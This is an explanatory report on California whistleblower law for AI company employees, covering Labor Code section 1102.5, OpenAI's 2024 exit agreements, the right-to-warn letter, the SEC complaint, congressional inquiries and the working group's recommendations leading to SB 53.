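# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

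## What is whistleblower protection, and what did California law already cover?

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to a person or body that can act on it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid the organisation to punish them for doing so. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggested in a short section that California consider such protection for people at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including when they warn about risky conduct that breaks no law. The report came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, which wrote part of the suggestion into law.

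Insiders are of interest because they have information about AI that outsiders lack. Most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices is what the developer chose or was required to publish, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of an early version of the bill, added that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without information from inside the companies. An engineer who has seen a bad test result may therefore be one of very few people who can tell a regulator about it, but her salary comes from the company she would be reporting.

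### Retaliation and the protected disclosure

Retaliation is punishment by an employer for a disclosure. In a notice to employers, the California Department of Industrial Relations lists discharge, demotion, suspension and discipline of any kind as forms of retaliation. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it, and many honest warnings are not protected. Legislators set conditions on who may make a disclosure, what it may be about, who may receive it, and what the person making it must believe. A disclosure must meet all four conditions.

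Whom a whistleblower law protects depends mostly on employment status. Some laws cover only employees, while others also cover contractors, volunteers or board members. Many laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but some also protect reports of dangers that no law forbids. The laws commonly protect reports made to government agencies and to people inside the company who have the power to fix the problem. An employee who goes to someone the law doesn't include, such as a journalist, can lose protection even if everything she says is true.

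A person who speaks up often has only part of the picture, so it matters how the law tests her belief. A good-faith test looks at whether she was sincere, while a reasonable-cause test looks at whether she had objective grounds for her belief. She can meet the second test even if she later turns out to have been wrong. But a tester who misreads a chart that any colleague would have read correctly may be sincere and still lack reasonable cause.

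If a disclosure fails to meet any one of these criteria, the ordinary rule of American employment applies, and the employer can dismiss the worker for almost any reason. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, divides the subject in much the same way and adds remedies, meaning what the employee can recover and what the employer has to pay. Remedies affect whether employees dare to make a disclosure, though not whether it qualifies for protection.

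### Section 1102.5

California had a general whistleblower law long before anyone proposed one for AI. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) applies to every industry, so it already protected engineers at AI companies.

The law covers both public and private employees. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, which handles retaliation complaints, says this includes employees of the state, counties, cities, school districts and the University of California. Employees are protected even when making such disclosures is part of their job, so a company cannot answer a safety tester's claim by arguing that it paid her to report problems.

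The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a violation of or failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She does not have to prove the violation, or even be right about it.

She can take the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. She may also give information or testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. She does not have to go to her manager first. These recipients do not include the press or the general public.

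The California Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosures that meet these conditions. An employer also may not punish an employee because it believes she has disclosed information or may do so in future, even if she has not yet contacted anyone. Nor can she be punished for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation, for having used these rights in an earlier job, or because a member of her family is a whistleblower.

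The section also bars employers from making, adopting or enforcing any rule, regulation or policy that prevents employees from making these disclosures. The ban does not apply to policies that keep lawyer-client communications, physician-patient communications or trade secrets confidential, or to action against employees who breach that confidentiality. The trade-secret exception may seldom come up in most workplaces, but it could matter a good deal at an AI company, where managers may regard training methods and unpublished test results as trade secrets. The section gives no guidance on where a trade secret ends and evidence of a violation begins.

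An employer that retaliates is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. When setting the penalty, the Labor Commissioner must consider, among other things, the economic or mental harm and how much the violation discouraged other people from using their rights. A court can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office, the employer may also have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. The penalty is trivial for a large AI company, so any real deterrent has to come from these other remedies and the prospect of a public lawsuit.

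### Proof and the hotline

Employers who fire someone for talking to the authorities tend to give another reason, such as poor performance or a reorganisation, so the outcome of a case depends on who has to prove what. Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code divides the burden of proof into two steps.

The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her protected activity was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. It need not be the only factor or the main one. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons independent of that activity. California's standard civil jury instructions, known as CACI, equate clear and convincing proof with high probability.

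Suppose a developer dismisses a tester two weeks after she reports a violation to the state, and says it was shrinking her team. She might point to the timing and to an angry message from her manager. If this persuades the jury that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company can still avoid liability, despite its retaliatory motive, by showing that it would very probably have dismissed her even if she had not made the report. Showing only that the reorganisation was real is not enough.

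This rule dates from 2003, but for years some courts kept using an older method from federal discrimination cases, under which the employee could have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this practice in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), holding that section 1102.6 governs claims under section 1102.5. The decision helped employees because a contributing factor is much easier to prove than a pretext.

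Another companion provision, section 1102.7 of the California Labor Code, requires the state Attorney General to maintain a whistleblower hotline. It takes information about possible violations of statutes, rules or regulations, and about breaches of a company's fiduciary duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General refers each call to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. During the initial review, the officials who handle the call must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. The hotline is open to "persons", not only to employees, so a contractor can use it too. But confidentiality during the initial review protects a caller much less than a right to sue over a dismissal does.

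### Dangerous but lawful

Suppose that in early 2025 a tester at a California AI company finds that a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. The company's safety policy calls for delaying the release in such a case. Her managers read the results but release the model on schedule. No statute or regulation requires the test, the policy or the delay. She takes the results to the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

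Section 1102.5 does not apply. She was an employee who went to a government agency with good evidence, but her evidence was of a danger, and the section covers evidence of a violation. The section could apply if the company had assured its investors that it had postponed the release, because the same test results might then point to fraud. It could also apply if she had reasonable cause to think that an existing law forbade the release, even if she was mistaken. Her protection would therefore depend on incidental facts of the case, and not on how dangerous the model was.

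The gap concerns danger to the public. Under the notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, an employee who reports unsafe working conditions or work practices is a whistleblower. An employee who complained of a hazard in her own laboratory would therefore have a much stronger claim to protection than one who warned of a hazard to the public.

Section 1102.5 relies on other laws to define what employees can report, so it protects most in heavily regulated fields. A bank employee can compare her employer's conduct with many regulations, but far fewer existed for frontier AI. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found that the country still had no comprehensive regulatory framework for developing the technology safely. Laws on fraud, privacy and employment applied to AI companies as they did to other companies, but few rules addressed the dangers that worried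 the people building the models.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations defended this limit. They argued that lawmakers had deliberately tied protection to illegal acts so that everyone could tell which reports qualified. The argument has merit, because both sides can look up a statute, whereas competent researchers may disagree about whether a given model is dangerous. But the limit leaves the tester in the example unprotected, however well founded the warning is.

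The limit also affects what a new law would need to contain. In comments on the working group's draft, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that section 1102.5 already protected AI employees who report violations, so a special law protecting the same reports would probably be redundant (Bullock and Arnold (2025), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*). To be worth passing, they wrote, a new law would have to add something, such as protection for good-faith disclosure of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

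Section 1102.5 also does not cover contractors, whatever they report. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission, especially for AI, because developers often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The section does, however, bind "client employers", broadly businesses that take on workers through a labour contractor such as a staffing agency. The institute also thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could try to argue in court that she is really an employee. An independent specialist hired for a month to probe a new model would have a hard time making that argument. According to the institute, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers both contractors and reports of dangers to public health and safety.

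### Frontier models and the road to SB 53

The working group limited its study to foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and that other companies can build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues' examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0, but newer systems have since overtaken all three. A statute needs a more stable definition, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

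The events that led to SB 53 began on 4 June 2024, when current and former employees of AI companies published the right-to-warn letter, an open letter asking to be free to raise concerns about risk. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and protected employees who reported noncompliance. The same month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead what became the working group. The group released a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which added a new chapter to the Labor Code, beginning at section 1107, for certain employees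 who warn of catastrophic risks. The legislature left section 1102.5 of the code as it had stood since January 2024, so both laws are now in effect.

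## Why did AI company employees ask for a right to warn?

Most of the people who signed the right-to-warn letter of June 2024 were current or former OpenAI employees. Less than three weeks before they published it, the public had learned about the exit agreements OpenAI required departing staff to sign. These agreements explain much of the letter, because they kept people quiet before any question of whistleblower law could arise.

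### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, announced that they were leaving, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that other former employees were saying nothing because OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

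Equity is a share in the value of a company. Employees usually earn it over several years, and they regard the portion that has vested as pay they have already earned. OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, according to Piper's second article for Vox, of 22 May, and a departing employee could have millions of dollars at stake.

The threat rested on two documents. OpenAI (2024) told the employee, in a letter confirming her resignation, that she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested "units", the company's form of equity. The release was a 25-paragraph contract that became void if she did not sign it within seven days. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and OpenAI gave only permission to keep the units she had already earned.

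By signing, she gave up nearly every legal claim she might have against the company, including whistleblowing claims under federal or state law. She promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms of the contract secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. She also promised not to disclose proprietary information without the written consent of the chief operating officer. The contract defined that information to include policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets. If OpenAI proved that she had broken any of these promises, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees from her.

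The contract did not prevent a former employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency, giving an agency information or taking part in its investigation, although she waived any money she might recover as a result. She could therefore take evidence of fraud to a regulator. But if she thought a lawful product was dangerous, there might be no regulator with authority over it, and she could not safely tell a journalist or an outside scientist.

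OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company required the signature within seven days. Another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect his equity and that the company was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

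After one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. It warned him in new papers that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for current and former employees to sell. He would still own his units, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing from him, but he might never be able to sell them.

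Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Piper's second article made it harder to believe that he had not known. She had obtained incorporation papers, signed by Altman on 10 April 2023, for the holding company that managed the equity. They included the 60-day rule and clauses that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman may not have read the clauses, but his signature means that responsibility for them lay at the top of the company.

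Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent a memo to former employees. CNBC saw the memo, and NBC Los Angeles carried its report. OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the former employee had signed the agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers.

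Former employees remained bound if their non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore said the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suspected that some prominent safety researchers had never received the memo, and pointed out that anyone still bound could not say so. This was a guess, but secrecy about the agreements made the company's assurances hard for outsiders to check.

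Piper described no case in which OpenAI had cancelled vested equity, but the threat of it had been enough to make most of the former employees give in.

### Who signed the letter, and what they argued

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter to advanced AI companies in general (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Former employees Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while four current and two other former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current AI company employee to sign by name.

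The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook. None of the three signed as an employee, so their endorsements gave the letter scientific standing but no inside knowledge.

The signatories warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce these risks together. But they did not expect companies with strong financial incentives to accept effective oversight willingly, or special corporate structures to solve the problem. The remark about structures fits OpenAI, where a nonprofit board governed a for-profit company.

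The employees argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies have only weak duties to share any of this information with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

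But the signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself, which might be failing to act. OpenAI's exit papers support this, except that they allowed disclosures to government agencies, which the signatories did not mention. The signatories offered no comparable documents from other companies, so their word was the only support for the claim about the industry as a whole.

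The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they concern illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is one such protection. Some signatories also feared retaliation, and they referred to earlier cases in the industry without naming any.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He said he had given up his vested equity so that he could criticise the company, VentureBeat reported. Few people could afford to do the same, so oversight that depends on employees can hardly require it of them.

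### The four principles

The signatories called on AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering" a vested economic benefit. A ban only on cancelling equity would have left OpenAI free to shut critics out of tender offers, but "hindering" covers both. The principle applies only to concerns about risk, so a company could still hold a former employee to a promise not to mock its products or managers.

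The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories did not describe how this process would work. Presumably, employees should be able to check that the company cannot identify them, rather than rely on its promise not to try. The board can overrule managers, a regulator can use whatever legal powers it has, and independent experts can judge technical claims that a general regulator might not understand.

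The third principle is a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise risk-related concerns with the same recipients or with the public if they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. They would not have to try private channels first. For example, a researcher could write in a newspaper that her company spends too little time testing its models, as long as she did not reveal how it builds or tests them.

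The signatories were more cautious in the fourth principle, which covers confidential information. Under it, a company would not retaliate against an employee who publicly shared risk-related confidential information after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

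Suppose a tester has unpublished results indicating that a model helps users make a biological weapon. If the company has the anonymous process, she first takes the results to the board, the regulator or the independent experts. She may publish what is needed to explain the danger only if they fail to deal with it. If the company has no such process, she may go public immediately. A company could therefore limit public disclosure of its secrets by building a channel that its employees have reason to trust.

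The signatories wanted public disclosure to remain possible, which went beyond section 1102.5. But for confidential information, they treated it as a last resort wherever a working alternative existed. Accounts of the letter often leave out this order of steps, which makes the signatories seem to demand a general licence to leak.

The letter's signatories cited the weakness of whistleblower law as a reason for companies to act, but did not ask legislators to change the law. Appealing to the companies was practical because they controlled the contracts that silenced people and could drop them in days, as OpenAI had just done in part. However, employees of a company that refused to make the commitments would gain nothing. The letter also included no penalty for a company that broke its commitments and named no one to decide whether it had.

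### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reasons for secrecy other than hiding danger. A competitor could copy an expensive training method from a single document, and a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone misuse the model. Politicians who sympathised with the employees shared the worry about misuse. When Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators (2024) questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in July, they also asked how it prevented foreign adversaries from stealing its models and research.

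The letter partly addresses both concerns. Employees could criticize the company openly only if they protected trade secrets, and those with confidential information would normally take it first to a few recipients who could examine it without publishing it. This matters most for security, because an expert body could check a report of a dangerous flaw while the company fixed it, without revealing anything outsiders could exploit.

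Disclosure is harder to judge after those channels have failed. The principle on confidential information does not include the condition about trade secrets, and its only limit on content is that employees should avoid unnecessary disclosure. An employee would have to decide whether the board's response amounted to failure and how much the public needed to know. She might be wrong, and nobody can take back published technical details. But if the company made the decision, managers could describe any slow or empty response as a process still under way, which would defeat the principle's purpose. The signatories did not say what makes a process adequate, when it has failed or who should settle a disagreement about either.

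### How the companies and others replied

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a commentary on the letter, found the accusations in the accompanying press coverage thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The commentary acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the critics said so little.

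Microsoft had reversed its denial by August, when Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman. The test had taken place in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. One confirmed complaint is little evidence of how accurate employees' warnings are in general. But the company that ran the test had first given outsiders a flat denial, and it took an insider's account and press scrutiny to correct it.

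Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, doubted that the letter would achieve much. She told TechRepublic that large technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them, and that letters from employees have little effect without public support. She thought pressure on boards or from investors might work better.

Her forecast about the contracts was too pessimistic. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. OpenAI had already partly adopted the principle on criticism before the letter appeared. But when Vox asked about tender offers in May, OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the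 same price and that it did not expect this to change. This was a prediction rather than the commitment the signatories asked for.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers used existing law to file a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. Their lawyers followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported on it on 13 July. The lawyers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible violations of securities law.

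Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists the whistleblowers' four main allegations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for disclosures to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to keep the agreements containing these violations secret and give up compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers. The SEC can pay such awards when a tip leads to successful enforcement.

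The exit papers that Vox published support some of these points better than others. Their general permission to give information to state and federal agencies weakens the allegations about disparagement and consent, although an employee who read only the consent clause might well think she needed the chief operating officer's approval to speak to the SEC. The waiver of money is harder for OpenAI to explain, though it could argue that part of the wording covered only recovery from OpenAI itself, and SEC awards come from the government. Outsiders cannot fully assess the complaint because it also rested on exhibits that the lawyers kept confidential.

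OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken back equity might not have been a defence. Legal Dive explained that the SEC can find a violation when an agreement discourages people from contacting it, even if the employer never enforces the agreement. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that barred employees from collecting whistleblower awards, and fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. Correcting the contracts might not have been enough either. The lawyers, in their letter to Gensler, which Law360 published, cited the SEC's 2015 action against the engineering company KBR. The agency sanctioned KBR even though it agreed to rewrite its terms and contact the employees who had signed them.

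The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, make the company inform past and current staff of their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, and AIWI found no public record of the agency acting.

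Even if the lawyers had succeeded, the signatories of the right-to-warn letter would have gotten only part of what they wanted. The SEC rule protects communication with the agency about possible breaches of securities law. The lawyers tried to connect the rule to AI safety by citing a 2023 executive order in which President Biden called on the whole government to reduce the risks of AI. But the order directed agencies to enforce existing laws, and a company with a dangerous model does not breach securities law unless, for example, it has misled investors about the model.

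### Letters from Congress

In their letter of 22 July, Schatz and his colleagues Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked him to remove any other term, such as exclusion from tender offers, that could penalise employees who raised concerns in public. OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and the senators asked whether it met the same standard itself.

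Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, where staff could raise concerns about AI safety as well as violations of law or policy. He wrote that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and made clear that employees could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency. He added that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. This sounded broader than its statement in May, which had made an exception for mutual agreements.

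The line predated the right-to-warn letter by about three months, yet four current OpenAI employees still signed the letter anonymously and called for an anonymous process. They may have thought that a company-run line fell short of their request, which was for a process whose anonymity they could verify and that also reached regulators and independent experts. Kwon's answer, as Warren and Trahan summarised it, did not settle whether the line met that request.

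Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August and cited the right-to-warn letter. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. This last question was about how the consent clause worked in practice, which nobody can judge from its wording. A spokesperson repeated that the company's policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

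Grassley also cited a Washington Post report in which OpenAI employees described rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, which the company had wanted to launch in May. Warren and Trahan cited the same tests in their letter of 8 August and wrote that OpenAI's employees appeared to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was released. They also quoted the open letter as saying that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but those words are not in it. The sentiment matches what Kokotajlo said about his own resignation, but the open letter did not make that accusation against any single company.

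Warren and Trahan pressed for details that would show whether the new arrangements worked, such as how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook conflicted with an employment or severance agreement. As they quoted it, the handbook's promise about government agencies was not limited to reports of illegal conduct, so on paper it went further than section 1102.5. But OpenAI could rewrite the handbook, and an employee deciding whether to report a danger that broke no law would need to know that the promise would hold if the company tried to enforce her contract.

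## What did the working group say about whistleblowers?

A few weeks after the members of Congress put their questions to one company, Newsom convened the working group, which had to advise the state on policy for the whole frontier AI industry. Its advice on whistleblowers is in section 3.3, "Protecting Whistleblowers", and takes up fewer than 800 words of a report of about 50 pages. It consists mostly of questions that legislators would have to answer.

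### Why the group wanted to hear from insiders

Bommasani and colleagues placed the section on whistleblowers in a chapter on transparency, after their advice on what developers should publish and how outsiders should test models. Their case for protecting whistleblowers starts from the fact that developers decide most of what the public learns about them. They expected employees and others to disclose information only under "exceptional circumstances", so they treated whistleblowing as a backstop for when publication and outside testing miss something important.

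The chapter follows the maxim "trust but verify". Officials should draw on what developers know about their technology, but someone independent should be able to check developers' claims. If a company announces that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, an outside researcher can test the released model herself, but she cannot find out whether the company ran its own tests in time or ignored a bad result, both of which an employee may know.

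The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani also helped write, to show how little developers publish. Researchers scored 14 major developers on the information they made public, and the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. These scores are good evidence that outsiders lack information, but not that employees would supply it if the law protected them. Section 3.3 gives no example of this happening at an AI company.

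The section has one sentence on the right-to-warn letter, in which the group wrote that current and former employees and AI researchers had argued for a right to warn. The group did not discuss any of the letter's four principles.

### The definition

Bommasani and colleagues defined whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, "generally employees", who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing" in an organisation. This definition doesn't fit the letter well, because an employee can find a danger without clear wrongdoing. For example, a tester might find that a new model can do something alarming even though her company has obeyed the law and followed its own rules. The group also suggested wider coverage, so it probably did not intend the definition as a limit. But a legislator who copied the definition into a bill could leave out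 many of the warnings that the letter's signatories had in mind.

The group drew its list of design questions from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. The questions of who may speak, about what and through which channel apply well enough to private companies. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in their comments on the draft that the act also protects an employee who reasonably believes she is disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The group did not mention this standard, although it went on to raise the problem that the standard addresses.

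### Who would be eligible?

According to Bommasani and colleagues, most existing protections apply to all employees of an organisation, especially in the private sector. Where a law leaves some employees out, another may cover them. In the federal government, for instance, separate statutes protect military personnel and intelligence agency staff.

The group wrote that "a central question" is whether whistleblower protections at AI companies should cover people other than employees, such as contractors. It said broader coverage might make companies more accountable but would cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks. The group didn't estimate this cost or say whether the benefit would justify it.

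Much of the cost would depend on what the law required. A developer would not need a new channel if the law only forbade it to punish a contractor for going to the Attorney General, but it would if the law also required it to receive and investigate contractors' reports. The group treated these requirements together, which makes covering contractors look more expensive than it has to be.

In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) also disputed the cost argument. It pointed to the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, which covers practically anyone who deals with a company in a professional capacity, including suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers, firms that evaluate models, and non-profits that help insiders. Companies with more than 50 employees must already run internal channels that these people can use. AIWI added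 that the "vast majority" of the AI companies in question already comply with the directive, and that OpenAI and Meta have public channels they could easily extend to the United States.

If AIWI is right, the extra channels would cost little. But it did not say how it arrived at "vast majority", and a company may also worry about the separate expense of lawsuits from contractors. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also proposes broader coverage that would include current and former employees and independent contractors, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

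A later study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), found that the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing in at least 90% of cases. This suggests that protecting employees matters most and that a law for them alone would miss few whistleblowers. But contractors may be rare among known whistleblowers partly because they have less protection. AI developers also often hire contractors for the safety tests most likely to reveal a danger.

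These hired testers could also miss out on the safe harbour that the working group favoured for third parties, which would shield research in the public interest from legal action and from bans under a company's terms of service. Section 3.2 distinguishes third parties, who have no commercial tie to the developer, from "second-party" contractors, who evaluate a model for its developer. A specialist whom a developer pays to attack its model is neither a third party nor an employee. If legislators limited the safe harbour to third parties and whistleblower protection to employees, she would have neither.

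### Which warnings would qualify?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that laws tend to protect a disclosure if it concerns an appropriate topic and the whistleblower follows the established reporting procedure. Many laws in different sectors focus on violations of law. The group saw this as a gap because some actions "may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" without breaking any existing law. Its example was "releasing a model without following the protocol laid out in a company's safety policy".

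This is close to the case of the tester whose company released a model on schedule despite its own safety policy. Section 1102.5 did not protect that tester. The group responded that policymakers "may consider" protections for a broader range of activities, and suggested they might draw on "good faith" reporting of risks in fields such as cybersecurity.

The group did not propose wording for this broader range, or say how serious or likely a risk would have to be. It also did not explain how good faith would work in an employment case, or say whether an employee should also need reasonable cause for her belief. The group suggested that a future law "may draw upon" the idea of good faith. The AI Whistleblower Initiative overstated this when it credited the group with calling for a threshold of "only" good faith.

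### Which route would she have to take?

The group named a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of disclosures. It wrote that there should be a clear process for reporting safely, with secure and perhaps anonymous channels. It believed a clear process would help hold companies to account and guard against the exposure of trade secrets and the misuse of dangerous information.

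Bommasani and colleagues did not say whether an employee should have to go to the board before the government. They also left out two recipients named in the right-to-warn letter, an independent organisation with technical expertise and, as a last resort for confidential information, the public. These omissions matter because the group treated following the procedure as a condition of protection. Under a law that took this approach, an employee who wrote to a newspaper after her board ignored her could lose protection unless the legislature added the press to the list.

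The group cited the EU's AI Act as an example of a reporting route. The act lets people report infringements of it to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the European market. Because the act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, more kinds of risky conduct count as infringements in Europe than in California. But it still protects only warnings about a breach of law, so it offers little help with dangers that no law covers.

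Elsewhere in the chapter, in its guidance on trade secrets, the group wrote that companies could disclose sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided that the government kept it secure. The same reasoning supports letting employees take confidential test results to a government office that keeps them secure, but Section 3.3 does not make this argument.

### How far does existing law reach?

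The last part of the section covers existing laws. Bommasani and colleagues cited Newsom's 2023 executive order on generative AI, which told state agencies to review their existing powers, and suggested that the state could consider those powers for AI whistleblowing as well. They observed that whistleblower laws generally protect public employees better than private ones, but that private companies build most foundation models. They added that when a government buys AI from a company, public-sector protections may sometimes extend to the company's employees.

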